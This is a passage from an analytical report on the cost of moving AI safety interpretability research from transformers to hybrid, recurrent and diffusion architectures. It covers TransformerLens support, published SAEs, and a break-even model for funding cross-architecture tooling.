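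| Reduced output | 2 to 4 person-months | 4 to 12 person-months | 24 to 48 person-months |
| Total | About $32,000 to $65,000 | About $165,000 to $317,000 | About $720,000 to $1.3 million |

*The GPU-hours are calculated and all person-months are assumed. The totals are calculated from them.*

The first column describes a new hybrid model, such as another Qwen release with Gated DeltaNet and softmax layers. The adapter and the SAEs would take about as much work for a new transformer, so only the reduced output is largely due to the architecture. The reduced output may also be all the group has to absorb in practice, since the library's developers often write the adapter and the model's developer may publish SAEs. A group that uses only probes and steering vectors on the residual stream could lose less than two person-months.

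**A purely recurrent model.** Methods for the residual stream would still work, but the model would have no softmax layers where the group could start with familiar attention analyses. The largest uncertainty is whether the group needs a dictionary for the recurrent state. Without one, the total falls to between 5 and 15 person-months, or $75,000 to $225,000. If the model used Mamba-2 layers, for which TransformerLens already has a component and an exact attention grid, the software estimate would fall to the hybrid's level.

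The entries may also overlap. A researcher who spends two months writing hooks for a new layer learns how the layer works in the process, so adding the time spent on software to the output lost while learning probably counts some months twice.

**No residual stream.** This scenario is hypothetical for now. Mamba, RWKV, Qwen3.5 and the diffusion models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B all have a residual stream. It matters because a residual stream makes the final vector a sum:

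x_final = x₀ + Σ (output of each layer)

Researchers can therefore attribute part of a word's score to each layer, or compare a direction at layer 5 with one at layer 20. If each layer replaced the vector with a new one, the final vector would be the output of nested functions, f₃₂(f₃₁(…f₁(x₀))), rather than a sum of the layers' contributions. There would be no reason to expect the logit lens to work, and SAEs in neighbouring layers would no longer describe the same space.

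The software range in the third column assumes a project like TransformerBridge, with one or two people working for a year. The other entries in that column mean little more than "several times as much". A group could still use nnsight to train probes on whatever vectors the system passes between its parts, and to patch those vectors from one run into another, before building anything else.

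## Do these costs keep safety groups from studying new architectures?

Switching costs have probably slowed some groups, but there is little evidence that they keep safety groups from studying new architectures. Researchers published work on Mamba two years before TransformerLens supported it, and work on Qwen3.5 within about a month of its release. Few others went on to study Mamba, but lack of interest, which is not lock-in, explains that at least as well as switching costs do.

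### How long researchers waited

Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba in December 2023. Qwen3.5 came out on 16 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*. The next day, Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, noted that the only open-weight version was an 807 GB download. Few academic groups can run a model that large, so most had to wait for the smaller versions.

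Studies of those smaller versions appeared in March. Borobia and colleagues deleted components of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They chose models with under a billion parameters partly so that others could repeat the work on a single GPU. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) described SAEs for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and used them to steer behavioural traits. One probe predicted how the model handles risk well (R² = 0.795), but steering along its direction had no effect, whereas steering with a probe for another trait, which had almost the same score, changed the model's behaviour.

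| Model | Event | Date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Gu and Dao publish the architecture | December 2023 | |
| | Paulo and colleagues test steering, lenses and probes | April 2024 | 4 months |
| | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso publish a circuit study | July 2024 | 7 months |
| | TransformerLens 3.0 adds preliminary support | 17 April 2026 | 28 months |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba releases the first models | 16 February 2026 | |
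| | Borobia and colleagues publish deletion tests | March 2026 | 1 month |
| | *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports SAEs | March 2026 | 1 month |
| | TransformerLens supports the model in a full release | 17 April 2026 at the earliest | At least 2 months |
| | Alibaba's team publishes *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | 3 months |
| | Zeng and colleagues trace retrieval in six Qwen3.5 models | Autumn 2026 | 8 to 9 months |

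TransformerLens gives no date for its Qwen3.5 adapter. The adapter needs TransformerBridge, however, so no full release could have included it before version 3.0.

The earliest research on both models appeared before the library supported them. But these dates only reflect how quickly the fastest groups moved, and lock-in concerns typical groups. Suppose 100 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of first publishing on a new architecture in any given month. There would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one group publishes in the first month, but after a year more than half would still not have published.

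### What the early studies used

Most of the early researchers whose tools are known wrote their own tools or used plain PyTorch. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used MambaLens, and Arora and colleagues used a plain PyTorch version of Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a study of circuits in Mamba, appeared in February 2026, two months before TransformerLens 3.0. When the two studies of Qwen3.5 appeared in March, TransformerLens 3.0 was available only in beta.

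The simplest kind of work needs very little software. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a Hugging Face page, describes an SAE from an outside group that wanted to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The page's sample code records the output of the MLP in one layer, using a PyTorch hook that takes a single line to attach. The model's recurrent layers made no difference to that line.

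Some groups also trained SAEs that nobody had published. Hugging Face's *REINS-SAE* provides SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5-4B, which *Qwen-Scope* leaves out. It accompanies a paper accepted at EMNLP 2026, a language processing conference. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for two Qwen3 transformers using an existing library's default settings.

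*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares ways of making steering vectors and uses published SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. It reports no SAE experiments for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the researchers found no suitable open SAE. This is direct evidence that missing tools limit research, but Qwen2.5 is a transformer, so a change of architecture didn't cause the problem.

By October 2026, hybrids were appearing in research that was not about architecture. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of heads, which it calls lesions, modelled on disorders such as Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. In Qwen3.5 models, it used the same search for softmax and Gated DeltaNet heads. Gated DeltaNet heads were the majority in all 16 lesions. Softmax heads made up 19.2 per cent of the heads in these lesions, compared with 14.3 per cent expected by chance,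 but the excess remained significant in only two lesions after correction for the number of tests.

### How many projects depend on TransformerLens?

In 2025, more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens, according to a comment by Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali on the library's Manifund page. They included projects from Meta and the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Callum McDougall added that the library had been invaluable in creating the ARENA course.

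The figure is a rough measure of how widely TransformerLens is used. It probably includes abandoned projects and leaves out private code, and it doesn't show whether anybody wanted to study another kind of model. Since version 3.0, the library can also load hybrid models, so a project that depends on it isn't necessarily limited to transformers.

Nobody seems to have published a count of interpretability papers by architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's tools, recorded which architecture each included work addressed, so it might provide one. But that count would cover only the works the reviewers selected, and they set out to map the tools, not to measure how researchers spend their time.

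### Why did most research stay on transformers?

The difficulty of switching may be one reason safety groups don't study new architectures more. Larson wrote that TransformerLens's support for new models had "lagged behind the field" and that requests for particular models kept accumulating. Neel Nanda had often heard the same complaint. Some users clearly wanted models they could not load. But many of those models were probably transformers, since Larson hoped to add the most requested ones within three months, while he put better support for recurrent and hybrid models among the goals for the coming year.

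Groups may also have kept studying transformers because those were the models in wide use. In 2024, groups would have learned little about those models by studying Mamba. Qwen3.5 made newer architectures more relevant, since its hosted version ranked 13th of the 158 models Epoch AI was tracking when it came out. A group with no reason to switch in 2024 could therefore have had a good one in 2026, even if switching was just as hard.

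The choice is still difficult even with strong hybrids available. According to a post on Hugging Face, every major Chinese laboratory now has its own approach to attention. A group that learns Gated DeltaNet this year may find that next year's most important model uses something else, so waiting can be sensible even for a group that expects to leave transformers eventually.

A third possible reason is that groups want to compare their results with earlier ones, but this also discourages switching from one transformer to another. *Where Steering Signals Come From* appeared in July 2026 and still relied on SAE suites from 2024, although Google had since published a suite for a newer Gemma family.

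Developers also influence the choice by deciding which models get free SAEs. Alibaba's team used the base version of six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* and the instruction-tuned version of the other, Qwen3.5-27B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B but does not let visitors run their own text through the model. Funders can have a similar influence by paying for shared computing such as NDIF.

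The field's history is evidence against strong lock-in. Before 2021, some of its best-known work was on convolutional networks, which process images. Chris Olah and others had built tools to visualise these networks and traced circuits in them that detect curves. Many of these researchers moved to transformers once language models became important, and Barez and colleagues now describe large-scale studies of circuits and features in modern convolutional networks as limited. Existing tools and habits did not prevent this move, although the field was much smaller then and had fewer shared tools to give up.

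### An observation that would separate the explanations

MambaLens gave researchers hooks for Mamba in 2024, but *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* notes that interpretability research stayed mainly on transformers even though such tools were available. If missing hooks had been the main obstacle, more people should have moved, so this is evidence against software as the main explanation. We can infer less about the other costs, because groups considering Mamba still had no large SAE suite, few colleagues working on the same model and little prospect of seeing it in a major product.

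*Qwen-Scope* makes a better test possible because it provides matching sets of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, a transformer, and Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid. Anyone could count how many papers use each set over the next two years. Because Qwen3.5-9B is also the newer model, adding a transformer released at about the same time, with its own SAEs, would separate a preference for transformers from a preference for older models.

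| What researchers choose when SAEs for all three models are free | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The older transformer over both newer models | Comparability with earlier results |
| The newer transformer over the hybrid | The cost of learning the hybrid, or doubt that hybrids matter |
| The hybrid about as often as the newer transformer | No large barrier specific to architecture |

The second pattern would still be ambiguous. Someone could resolve it by offering an experienced engineer for two months to a random half of the groups that say they are interested in hybrids. If the groups with an engineer started studying hybrids much more often than the others, the engineering work was holding them back. If neither half started, the groups probably saw too little value in it, despite their stated interest.

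If safety groups avoid hybrids because they would have to adapt their tools and expertise to recurrence, then groups that use probes on the residual stream have less to relearn and should start studying hybrids sooner than groups that study attention heads. If the groups just lack interest in hybrids, there should be no such difference. Counting studies by both method and model would test this without an experiment.

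### The worry about fixed structure

Matt Farr makes a broader criticism in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a sequence of posts from late 2025. Farr credits the original ideas to a researcher named Sahil and names Aditya Prasad as a recent co-author. Groundless, the group behind the work, lists the accompanying paper on its *Research* page under "Matt Farr et al." According to that page, BlueDot's technical AI safety course uses the paper.

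The sequence argues that mechanistic safety research depends on two assumptions. The first, which it calls "fixity of structure", is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to remain relevant as the systems become more capable. The second is that researchers can use that structure to predict how a system will behave. The first assumption could fail if people invent a new architecture, if AI systems help design new ones, or if a system learns to modify itself.

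This is a different problem from lock-in. A group that can retool cheaply loses little when the structure changes, whereas a group can be locked in to an architecture that never changes at all. The two meet when change is fast. If a group needs T months to rebuild its tools for each architecture, and a new one replaces the old every k months, the share of its time left for research is

1 − T/k

If T is 3 months, an architecture change every two years leaves a group 88 per cent of its time for research, and a change every four months leaves 25 per cent. At the faster pace, even a group willing to switch every time would spend most of its time switching. AI-designed architectures could plausibly make changes that frequent, but AI could also shorten T, as it seems to have done for adapters.

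Stephen Casper, who has criticised interpretability research for relying on toy problems and cherry-picked examples, was fairly relaxed about a change of architecture. When a reader asked whether existing work would become obsolete if transformers did not lead to general AI, Casper replied that some methods do not depend on the model and others have close analogues in other architectures. For example, Casper considered the fact-editing method ROME specific to transformers, but not its two components, tracing where a fact has its effect and making a small, targeted change to a weight matrix.

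That prediction has held up well so far. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of Mamba-2, cites the adaptation of ROME to Mamba and methods for attributing Mamba's outputs, measuring token interactions and steering the model. The MoSSAIC sequence concedes that the changes to date have been minor and that researchers have made progress in reworking their techniques.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) is a more recent example of an analogue that took real work to build. It gives each input token a positive or negative score for its contribution to an output, by comparing the model's activations with a set of reference activations and passing the differences backward. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method first divides the contribution between the query and the memory. It then divides the memory's share among the latest key, value, gates, and the memory as it stood one token earlier, and repeats this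 back through the text.

Even when a method carries over to a new architecture, its findings may not. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* compares circuits in Mamba and transformers and reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. A result like this does not refute Casper's reply, which concerns methods, but it does mean that a safety group would have to repeat its experiments on each new architecture, even if its tools worked there immediately.

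Self-modifying systems are a harder case, and the experience with Mamba and Qwen3.5 provides little evidence about them. Those architectures stayed fixed while people studied them, and their developers published both the equations and the weights.

### Independent groups and company teams

Nanda funded TransformerBridge because he thought open-source tools speed up the work of people outside large organisations. Academic and independent groups usually share public libraries and published SAEs, so how easily they can switch architectures depends on what other people maintain. They can choose which model to study, but they get only the access its developer allows.

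A safety team at an AI company has less choice of model because it is likely to study what the company builds. If the company adopts a hybrid, the team has a strong reason to study it, even if it is used to working on transformers. The team also has more resources, and the company can treat the tools as part of the cost of developing the model. Google DeepMind and Alibaba have both trained SAEs for two successive generations of their own models.

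Company teams can also use data that nobody else has. He et al. trained their SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, and point out that the Qwen team trained *Qwen-Scope*'s SAEs on Qwen3's proprietary pretraining text. Outsiders can repeat only the FineWeb-Edu training, and they cannot easily tell how much of any difference between the two sets of SAEs comes from the text.

This division has exceptions, since Meta appeared among the users of TransformerLens and some independent groups train their own SAEs. But lock-in is a more plausible problem for independent groups, because no product decision forces them to move and a group of three researchers is hurt more by losing one engineer's time than a company is. A company team instead risks building good tools for an unpublished architecture that nobody outside the company can use. Independent researchers would then be unable to check its findings,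 even if they were willing to switch architectures.

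## Is tooling that works across architectures worth funding now?

Independent safety groups depend on tools that other people maintain, so one funder can make a new architecture easier to study for many groups at once. Cross-architecture tooling means software, tests and trained artefacts that researchers can use on more than one kind of model architecture. Paying for it now makes sense if

p × q × (L + M × V) > C

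C is the cost today, p is the chance that the new architecture matters to safety work within the tool's life, and q is the chance that the tool fits that architecture. L is the later spending that the tool makes unnecessary, M is the number of months it saves each user, and V is the value of one month of all users' combined work. TransformerLens's first loading system lasted about four years, from 2022 to 2026, so three or four years is a reasonable guess for a tool's life.

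### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a tool costs $300,000 and 50 researchers would use it. At $15,000 a month each, a month of their combined work is worth $750,000. If the tool saves each of them two months, q is 0.5 and there is no other saving, the expected benefit is

p × 0.5 × 2 × $750,000 = $750,000p

and the project breaks even at p = 0.4. Every input here is made up for illustration, so it helps to see how the answer moves when one of them changes.

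| Change to the example | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Cost of $150,000 | 0.20 |
| Cost of $600,000 | 0.80 |
| 100 researchers | 0.20 |
| 20 researchers | 1.00 |
| Three months saved each | 0.27 |
| One month saved each | 0.80 |
| Half a month saved each | None: the project loses money even at p = 1 |
| q = 0.8 | 0.25 |
| q = 0.2 | 1.00 |
| $300,000 of later spending avoided | 0.33 |

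Doubling the number of users changes the result more than avoiding a later cost as large as today's. A funder should therefore ask who would use the tool before trying to forecast which architectures will be used.

The example also assumes that research is worth what it costs, which is generous if the research achieves little. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that interpretability had so far produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice. For a funder who thinks a month of white-box research is worth half a month's salary, the break-even p doubles to 0.8. A funder who expects the research to prevent a serious accident could reasonably set it far lower.

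### Hybrids are a safe guess with a smaller payoff

For hybrid models p is already close to 1, since Alibaba, NVIDIA and IBM have all released them. q is high too, because a developer can test the tool on real models before anyone relies on it. But a saving of two months per researcher is too much to expect, because each researcher probably loses only half a month to a month in moving to a hybrid, and a tool can't save more time than that.

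With p = 1, q = 0.9 and half a month saved, the benefit is 0.9 × 0.5 × $750,000 = $337,500, just above the cost. If only a quarter of a month is saved, the benefit falls to about $169,000 and the project loses money. Hybrids are therefore a good reason to fund small purchases, but a weak reason to fund another large framework. An adapter that takes $3,600 of an engineer's time pays for itself once it has saved its users a total of about a week of work.

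### Comparing funding now with funding later

The inequality compares funding a tool with never funding it, but a funder can also wait and see which architecture arrives. Suppose p is 0.5. In the original example, funding now has an expected net benefit of

0.5 × $750,000 − $300,000 = $75,000

Now suppose that a funder who waits pays only $150,000, because coding agents have improved, and gets a tool that fits 90 per cent of the time, because the developer can see the target. The tool arrives late, so it saves each researcher one month instead of two. The expected net benefit is

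0.5 × (0.9 × $750,000 − $150,000) = $262,500

Waiting is better here even though funding now passes the original test, and with these numbers waiting would be better at any p. If the funder can already build a tool that is 90 per cent likely to fit, however, funding now is better whenever p exceeds about 0.36. How well a funder can predict the next architecture therefore matters at least as much as how likely that architecture is to arrive.

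Researchers usually publish a new architecture before it is widely used. Yang and colleagues published Gated DeltaNet in 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5, which uses it, in February 2026, so anyone following the research had more than a year to prepare. A funder could wait until a design works at a useful scale and still have a tool ready before the design is common. Waiting would fail if a company developed a new architecture in secret, or if AI systems greatly shortened the time between paper and product.

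### Why hardware favours the transformer

The main reason to expect transformers to last is the amount of hardware and software that suits them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks lost out in this way for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors were slow at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips later proved good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

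Hooker also describes software lotteries. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules. People who wanted to build neural networks found both languages awkward and mostly used lower-level ones. An interpretability library that makes attention patterns easy to plot could similarly encourage researchers to study attention, though on a much smaller scale.

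The hardware lottery disadvantages new model designs because chips take a long time to develop. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and a chip is worth making only if its use lasts more than three years. Chip designers therefore aim at models that already sell. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips researchers used to train large models.

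The chip company Etched designed its Sohu chip to run only transformers. By its estimate, only 3.3 per cent of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100 do matrix multiplication, and much of the rest of the chip exists to keep it programmable. Etched gave up that flexibility to fit more arithmetic units on Sohu, and accepted that its chips would be "useless" if state space models or RWKV replaced transformers.

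That bet seems to have softened. Etched (2026) announced in June that its systems were running Mamba as well as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and that it had designed them for "models of all shapes". These are the company's own claims, and eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) notes that Etched had named no customers and published no independent benchmarks.

Other chip makers have moved towards the transformer. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds the weights of one transformer, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, reports that the company claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user and that nobody has yet published an independent test. Extropic, which makes chips that compute with random fluctuations, concentrated for years on other kinds of model. Its *Z1T* (2026) adapts transformer-like models to those chips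 because transformers account for so much of the demand, though the company still expects its hardware to lead to new kinds of model in the long run.

The hardware lottery mostly lowers p for architectures that run badly on today's chips. It hinders Gated DeltaNet much less, because that architecture's fast code processes tokens in blocks, which lets a GPU do most of the work as matrix multiplication.

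### Researchers who expect a replacement

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, thinks the field has become too narrow. In a conference talk reported by VentureBeat, he said he was drastically reducing the time he spends on transformers to look for something new. He compared the present with the years just before 2017, when researchers kept making small improvements to recurrent networks. The transformer soon made those improvements irrelevant. He blamed pressure from investors and competition between researchers for this narrowness, and added that the transformer works so well that few people feel the need to look for anything better.

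Jones is well placed to judge, but he gave no date, and he co-founded Sakana AI, a company that promotes its freedom to explore alternatives. His argument also gives some reason to doubt that the transformer will be replaced soon, because a field that explores little is less likely to find a replacement. Some safety researchers share his expectation because they think the best architecture is unlikely to be one found so early. Others reply that the transformer has changed little in years, and that any rival now has to beat a version that companies have spent enormous sums on.

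The move away from transformers might also be gradual. A residual stream makes it easy to add a new kind of layer beside the old ones and remove the old ones later, which is roughly how hybrids developed. There may never be a clear point when a model stops being a transformer, and tools that depend only on the residual stream would keep working throughout.

### Evidence on diffusion, recurrent and latent-reasoning models

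Diffusion is the best-developed alternative to generating text one token at a time. In August 2026, Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind wrote in *Continuous diffusion language models* that modern language models still mostly generate one token at a time. The paper also describes a revival of continuous diffusion, which adds noise to vectors, whereas the more common discrete methods mask or replace tokens. A tool built for the leading diffusion method of 2025 might therefore not work with the leading one in 2027.

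Recent diffusion models are fast, and some match small standard models on some tests. The table combines figures from three articles in The Decoder: *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* and *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. The developers supplied most of these results.

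| Diffusion model | Compared with | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA 8B, base version | Qwen2.5 7B | | Average score 63.9 against 63.3 |
| iLLaDA 8B, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | | Average score 67.1 against 77.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 of the same size | 1,107 tokens a second against 303 | Lower on every test |
| Mercury 2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 seconds to answer against 14.4 | 74 against 90 on science questions; 91 against 78 on competition mathematics |

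Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so matching it is a modest achievement. None of these models is close to the strongest systems of late 2026, which worry safety groups most. A cheap, very fast model could still matter to these groups, because developers can run many copies of it as agents.

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) provides the best reason to take diffusion seriously. Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, using less than 10 per cent as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. The resulting model can still generate text one token at a time with only a small loss of quality. A company with a strong standard model could therefore switch to diffusion quickly, which raises p. Fine-tuning also raises q, because it leaves much of the original model in place. Researchers could easily check this by testing whether a probe trained on Gemma 4 still works on DiffusionGemma.

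Hardware has been less of a barrier to text diffusion than some people expected. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that chips optimised for transformers might lead the field to neglect it. But when serving one user, DiffusionGemma uses a GPU more fully than a standard model does, because it refines 256 tokens at once. A GPU running a standard model for one user spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

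Purely recurrent models look less likely to matter soon. In the recent hybrids, 10 to 26 per cent of layers still use softmax attention, which suggests that developers find some direct access to earlier tokens worth keeping. Latent-reasoning models are the hardest to assess, because the companies with the strongest closed models disclose so little. None of the hybrid releases compared earlier depends on hidden reasoning, and all of them can write out their reasoning as text. A successful latent-reasoning model would matter to safety out of proportion to its market share, because researchers could not read its reasoning and would need white-box methods more.

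The table below puts rough numbers on this for the next three or four years. The numbers are judgements, and other informed people would choose different ones. The values of q are for a tool that reads and changes the residual stream.

| Departure | p | q | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid models | About 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Text diffusion | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Latent reasoning | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
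| Purely recurrent models | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| No residual stream | Below 0.1 | 0.1 | Below 0.01 |

In the illustrative calculation, the project breaks even when p × q reaches 0.2. Text diffusion only just reaches that level at the middle of its range, and the departures below it in the table do not. But a single tool might fit several departures. If they are independent, the chance that at least one matters and the tool fits it is about 0.38. This is the best argument for building tools that work across architectures instead of for just one. However, it assumes that a general tool costs no more to build, and waiting could still be better.

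### The case for paying now

Small sums have already made a difference. Neel Nanda's $13,000 paid for two months of work on TransformerBridge, when the main library was hard to extend. Nanda said in a comment on Manifund that he had suggested the application. He wanted to help people outside large organisations, and noted that the library was already popular. He also declared a conflict of interest, since he created TransformerLens and several of his projects would benefit, though he would make no money.

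Nanda's users wanted models that already existed, so he did not have to predict the next architecture, and p was close to 1. Better access to recurrent models came as a by-product. His grant is good evidence for paying to fix a problem that people already have, but much weaker evidence about whether to prepare for an architecture that nobody uses yet.

Maintenance also attracts too little money, according to people who depend on it. Callum McDougall, who used TransformerLens to create the ARENA course, wrote on Manifund that keeping such libraries running is "a neglected and difficult task". McDougall had an interest in the outcome, but researchers' incentives support the claim. They get much less credit for repairing somebody else's code than for a new method, and every group that uses a free library can leave the repairs to others.

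*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a more general argument for preparing early. It advises language researchers to anticipate new hardware and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available, partly because the software helps create a market for the hardware. Preparing early also makes sense for safety tools, which are most useful if they are ready before companies deploy a model. The market argument doesn't apply to them, however, because a good interpretability library is unlikely to persuade a company to adopt an architecture.

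*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* supports broader work for scientific reasons too. It reports that nearly all research in the field had covered three families of model: convolutional networks for images, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. Because so much of this research concerns transformers, researchers often cannot tell which findings are general. The paper suggests that they may need to study more kinds of model and look for approaches that apply to all of them. Barez and colleagues likewise see promise in working out which parts of interpretability depend on architecture.

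### The case for waiting

The strongest objection to funding this tooling now is that nobody knows which architectures it will need to support. A library for a latent-reasoning model has to assume something about where the reasoning happens and when it stops, and a wrong assumption could make the library useless. The objection is weak for hybrids, because their equations and weights are public. For architectures further from today's, it is a reason to fund work that would still be useful if such assumptions turned out to be wrong.

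Early abstractions can also be wrong even when developers can inspect the architecture. TransformerLens's attention grid for Gated DeltaNet left out the erasure step, although the developers had the layer's code. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with explanations. In 2023 researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, such as combining rotations. In 2024 a second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and fitted them into a broader framework. A library that had built the first account into its standard functions would have needed two rewrites. Developers can limit this risk by separating the code that accesses activations from the code that interprets them, so that a mistake in one function doesn't spread to the others.

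Coding agents may make it cheap to rebuild tools later, as they already seem to have done for adapters, but they may also reduce the cost of building tools now. A funder who waits for lower costs still loses months. Agents also make good tests more valuable, because they produce more code that somebody has to check.

Agents could also lower the value of white-box tools. Researchers now use language models as agents that choose and run their own experiments on another model. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave these agents no clear advantage over studying behaviour alone. If that remains true as the tools improve, much auditing could move to behavioural methods, which already work on any architecture.

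Companies that adopt a new architecture can build their own tools, and Alibaba and Google DeepMind have published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for their models. A funder should avoid paying for tools that a developer is about to release for free. But outsiders still need tools they control, because they can't check a company's claims using only what it decides to release. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Public tools won't help outsiders study closed models, though, unless they have access to the weights.

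The money also has other uses. Barez and colleagues worry that heavy spending on interpretability could divert resources from behavioural safeguards and safety training. They advise anyone planning a large investment to estimate how much safety it would add compared with the alternatives, and they would spread money across these areas.

Some people in the AI safety community also argue that today's alignment research would keep much of its value even if the first dangerous AI were not a language model. They expect behavioural evaluations and automated auditing to work on the new system almost unchanged. Researchers could ask coding assistants to repeat many existing experiments on it, and trustworthy language models could help to build and monitor it. Proponents accept that research on written reasoning would transfer badly, and that the new system might generalise differently, so a test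 for flattery that works on language models could predict nothing about it. On this view, researchers need not abandon work on current models for fear of a replacement, and funders have less reason to fund tools for the replacement in advance, except perhaps tools that make old experiments easy to repeat.

### What to buy

The purchases below differ greatly in how much value they would keep if the guess about the architecture were wrong, and they are listed from most to least durable. The costs are assumptions based on the same prices as before.

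| Purchase | Rough cost | What survives a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Research on methods with no architectural assumptions | $180,000 for a researcher-year | Nearly everything, if the research succeeds |
| Course material and training on recurrent and hybrid models | $30,000 | Most general skills; less of the detail about particular layers |
| Test suites that do not assume attention | $45,000 | Most tests, though some assume a residual stream or a fixed reading order |
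| Repeating known results on a non-transformer | $45,000 | Prompts, labelled data, scoring code and evidence about which findings are general |
| A year of maintaining adapters | $60,000 to $180,000 | The shared framework; few of the individual adapters |
| Pilot SAEs on three architectures | $50,000 | Training code and labelled text; none of the trained weights |

Methods that look inside a model and still work when its architecture changes are the most durable option, but also the least certain to produce anything. Some alignment researchers think alignment will need such methods, and they object to using "model-agnostic" only for methods that treat a model as a black box. However, general assumptions support few conclusions. For example, any AI model can be described as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, but that reveals almost nothing about whether it is deceptive.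 A more modest aim would be methods that assume only a network of vectors that researchers can read from and write to. Probes and activation patching already come close to this, so a funder could pay to make them more reliable before looking for new methods.

Training keeps its value across architectures because much of the skill is general. A researcher who has learned to ask where a model stores information, and which later computations can still read it, can ask the same about a diffusion model. A short course could have students run the same experiment on GPT-2 and on a small Mamba model, which would show them which of their habits depend on the attention mechanism.

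Tests offer the best balance of durability and immediate use. Several useful ones need no knowledge of what a layer computes:

- Running the model twice on the same input should give the same activations, within a known error.
- Replacing an activation with an exact copy of itself should change nothing.
- Replacing the whole residual stream before some layer, at every position, with the stream from another prompt of the same length should produce the other prompt's output.
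- Reading a text in one pass, or in two passes with the memory carried over, should give the same result.

The third test works for a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, because everything the later layers compute from the prompt starts from that stream. It would catch a hook that misses part of what a layer receives. Even these tests depend on assumptions, however. The fourth is designed for models that read from left to right. A diffusion model would fail it even if the library worked correctly, because its earlier positions can depend on later ones. Test writers should therefore state each assumption, so that a developer can see which tests apply to a new model.

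Repeating known results on another architecture would be worthwhile even if that architecture never became important. If Paulo and colleagues' Alice-and-Bob experiment also worked on Qwen3.5, researchers would have better evidence that a probe's ability to find the right answer doesn't depend on how a model moves information between tokens. If it failed, safety groups would want to know before relying on such probes in hybrid models. Either way, researchers could reuse the prompts and labels on the next architecture.

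Adapters and SAEs rank near the bottom because each one fits a particular model. This matters little for adapters today, because a wrong guess about hybrids is unlikely and researchers can use the adapters immediately. Pilot SAEs are harder to justify, because every new model needs its own set and the developer may publish a better one. The best reason to fund them is to answer a question that developers have left open, such as whether SAEs work as well on hybrids as on transformers.

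A funder with $300,000 could divide it instead of paying for one large framework. It could spend $180,000 now: $60,000 on adapters, $45,000 on tests, $45,000 on replicating results, and $30,000 on training. The other $120,000 could wait until a new design works in a model of several billion parameters and a major developer shows signs of adopting it. By then q would be much higher, and the tests would be ready to check whatever the remaining money paid for.
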